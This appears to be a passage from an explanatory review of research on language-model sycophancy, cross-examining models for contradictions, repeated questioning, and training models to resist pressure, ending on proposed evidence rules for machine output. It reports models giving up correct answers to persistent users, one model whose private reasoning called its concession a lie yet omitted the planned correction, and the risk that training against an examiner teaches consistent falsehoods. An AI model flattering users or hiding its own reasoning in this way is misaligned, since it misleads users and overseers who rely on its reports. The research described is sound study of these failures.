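The challenge itself may not have caused the improvement. The models gave their first answers without writing out any reasoning, so a long reply let them work through the question for the first time. A neutral request to think again might have helped just as much, but Lee, unlike O'Neill and Zajac in their experiment with children, did not include one for comparison.

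Other results are less favourable. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that two small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers under pressure but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that, on short factual questions, empty challenges led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. The kind of question may explain why results differ. A model can find a mistake in a calculation by redoing it, but it can't work out who composed a concerto by thinking longer if it never learned the name.

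### What the newer commercial models do

In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) tested eleven commercial models about 760,000 times. Each time, they restarted a conversation from the model's first answer, either with a line of pushback or without it. Comparing the two separates the effect of the pushback from any change the model would have made anyway.

On moral questions, the researchers counted changes of verdict without scoring any verdict as right or wrong, and the models' rankings depended on the kind of pushback. GPT-5 mini changed its verdict 38 points more often than without pushback when a user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, but only 5 points more often when the user objected mildly and offered no alternative. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13 points with the opposite opinion and 22 with the mild objection. A developer therefore can't rely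 on one general sycophancy score to predict how a model will respond to an opponent in debate.

Huang and Zhang also had six of the models trace a simple computer program by hand, a task with a definite answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually redid the calculation when challenged. After a mild objection, it gave up wrong answers 65 percentage points more often than right ones. Haiku 4.5 rarely showed new work, and when the user stated the opposite answer, it gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. Only Sonnet 4.6 would be worth challenging, though both models would have a high flip rate.

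Most of these figures are differences, but one part of the experiment gives both rates. The researchers replaced Sonnet 4.6's own answer with a worked solution they had written, which was either correct or contained one error. Under one kind of objection, the model corrected the faulty solution 57% of the time and abandoned the correct one 6% of the time. Under another, the rates were 38% and 4%. At those rates, challenging a set of such answers would correct more than it spoiled if less than about 90% of them were right. However, the test used only 21 settings of the problem, and some of its results did not clearly replicate on new ones.

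A single objection also understates what a determined questioner can do. Tang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *SPINE*, had a language model play a user who holds a false belief and finds a new argument for it in every message. They counted how often each model ended up asserting the false belief as true, on 100 questions:

| Model | Within 5 turns | Within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
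| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

For each model, these figures include 2 to 8 questions on which it did not state the truth at the start. The user was always wrong, so the experiment measures only the harm of persistence, not how often a persistent user who was right would correct a model.

The researchers could read some models' private reasoning. In 50 to 89% of the replies they analysed in which these models gave way, the reasoning still contained the correct position. In one conversation, DeepSeek V4 Pro finally agreed that traffic lights detect cars with weight sensors. Its reasoning described this as a lie and included a plan to add a corrective note, but the reply left the note out. This looks like the compliance that Righarts and colleagues found in children.

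### Questions that look for contradictions

Challenging a model's answers is a poor way to find errors if the model changes them whether or not they are right. An examiner can instead ask neutral questions and check whether the answers are consistent. *LM vs LM* (Cohen, Hamri and colleagues, 2023) took this idea from the courtroom. One model makes a claim, and a second model, or the same one with different instructions, acts as the examiner and writes questions about it. The examiner can ask follow-up questions for a few rounds before deciding whether the claim is true.

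In one example, a model claims that the Greek god of marriage is Hera. When asked directly who the god of marriage is, it answers Hymenaeus, and it describes Hera as the goddess of marriage and the wife of Zeus. The examiner rejects the claim without having told the model that it was wrong.

On one set of trivia questions, about 77% of ChatGPT's claims were true. The majority verdict of three examinations caught 81% of the false claims and, by a calculation from the published figures, wrongly rejected about 4% of the true ones. Asking ChatGPT whether it was sure caught 18% of the false claims and rejected about 1% of the true ones. That gives a d′ of roughly 2.6 for examination and 1.3 for the simple question, so examination was better at telling true claims from false ones and did not merely reject more claims.

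The method fails when false answers agree with one another. One model answered that an octahedron has eight corners, when it has six, and gave the same answer when the examiner asked how many it has. Cohen and colleagues read a sample of examinations and found that in about 80% of the cases where the examiner accepted a false claim, the model had also answered the examiner's questions falsely. The models in this experiment are several generations old. Newer ones may contradict themselves less, which would make their remaining errors harder to catch even if they made fewer of them.

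### Asking the same thing again

Repeating a question is a simpler way to look for inconsistency. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 136 groups of four closely related questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They asked 18 models each question six times and calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, for 16 correct answers in all.

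| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

Because small error rates add up over 16 answers, GPT-6.2 Astra would have got only about 70% of the groups entirely right if its errors had fallen at random. It did better because its errors were concentrated on a few questions that it almost always got wrong. Across the 18 models, questions that a model failed on all six tries accounted for about half of the shortfall.

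Repeating a question cannot expose errors of that kind. Suppose a model has an independent 20% chance of error on each try. If a developer asks each question 11 times and takes the majority answer, the error rate falls to about 1%. If the model instead always gets the same 20% of questions wrong, the majority answer is still wrong 20% of the time.

Asking related questions exposes more errors. When one of the better models made any error in a group of four related questions, it usually failed on just one and answered the other three correctly every time. But the related questions often had different correct answers, so an examiner who did not know those answers would see no contradiction. Asking a different model may not help either, since 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question in one group about spatial reasoning.

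Kelly and colleagues chose questions that at least one model had already answered incorrectly, so models would make fewer errors on ordinary questions. Nobody challenged the models' answers, so GPT-6.2 Astra's consistency is not evidence that it would keep its answers under challenge.

### A witness that can be reset and copied

If a lawyer asks a witness a misleading question, nobody can find out what the witness would have said without it. Researchers can find this out with a model by resetting it to its state before the question, and Huang and Zhang did so hundreds of thousands of times. Resetting is therefore a proven way to measure the effect of a question. There is much less evidence that earlier copies of a model can be used to catch a dishonest debater, as Barnes and colleagues proposed.

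A fresh copy of a model may also be more reliable to question than the one that gave the first answer, because it has not seen that answer. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025) found that models became more confident in an answer just from seeing that they had already given it, and then resisted contrary advice.

Developers have good reason to keep the copies apart, as English courts keep witnesses apart before they testify. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that unanimous wrong answers from other models undermined right answers much more than unanimous right answers helped correct wrong ones. If the copies exchanged answers, they might agree on an error that one of them would otherwise have exposed.

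### Training as rehearsal

Developers can train a model to resist pressure, much as American lawyers rehearse witnesses. Laban and colleagues trained an open model on artificial conversations in which its answers were challenged, and this reduced its loss of accuracy under challenge by 60%. As with witnesses, such training could also teach a model to keep its wrong answers.

Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test of this in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*. They trained four small models to keep correct answers when a user suggested a wrong one, then checked whether the models would still correct a wrong answer after reading a relevant reference note. On a fact-checking task, one Llama model gave way to pressure 33 percentage points less often after training, but it also used the note to correct its errors 54 percentage points less often.

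The training reduced yielding in 12 of 16 combinations of model and task. In 9 of those 12, the model also became less responsive to evidence, though sometimes only slightly. The same Llama model improved in both respects on questions about obscure facts, so the trade-off is not inevitable. Training on both skills together reduced the problem for most of the models but did not eliminate it.

Lee found something similar by adjusting Qwen3-4B's internal activity. One adjustment stopped the model from abandoning correct answers in a version of the test that did not allow reasoning, but it also cut the share of wrong answers corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. A written instruction not to change an answer without a reason, similar to the guidance in booklets for human witnesses, had no measurable effect.

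Training a model against an examiner that looks for contradictions could be more dangerous. A model rewarded when the examiner finds none might learn to be accurate, or it might learn to make its false answers agree. The second outcome is plausible because Cohen and colleagues' examiner missed consistent errors, but none of these experiments tested it. Developers can at least check for it by keeping some questions with known answers out of the training and seeing whether the examiner still catches the model's errors on them.

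### Machine output as evidence

Courts sometimes receive a program's output, such as a digital analysis of whether two works are similar enough to infringe copyright, with no witness to question about it. Under proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707, whose text Law360 reproduces, American federal courts could admit such output without an expert witness only if it met the reliability standards for expert testimony. The proposal drew more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026), and the American Bar Association opposed it as redundant. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that in June 2026 the committee that oversees all the federal rules sent it back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds that the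 drafters planned a small conference on it for the autumn. If courts adopted the rule as drafted, a judge would assess the program's reliability, but the other side would gain no right to rerun the program on altered inputs, the closest equivalent to cross-examining it.
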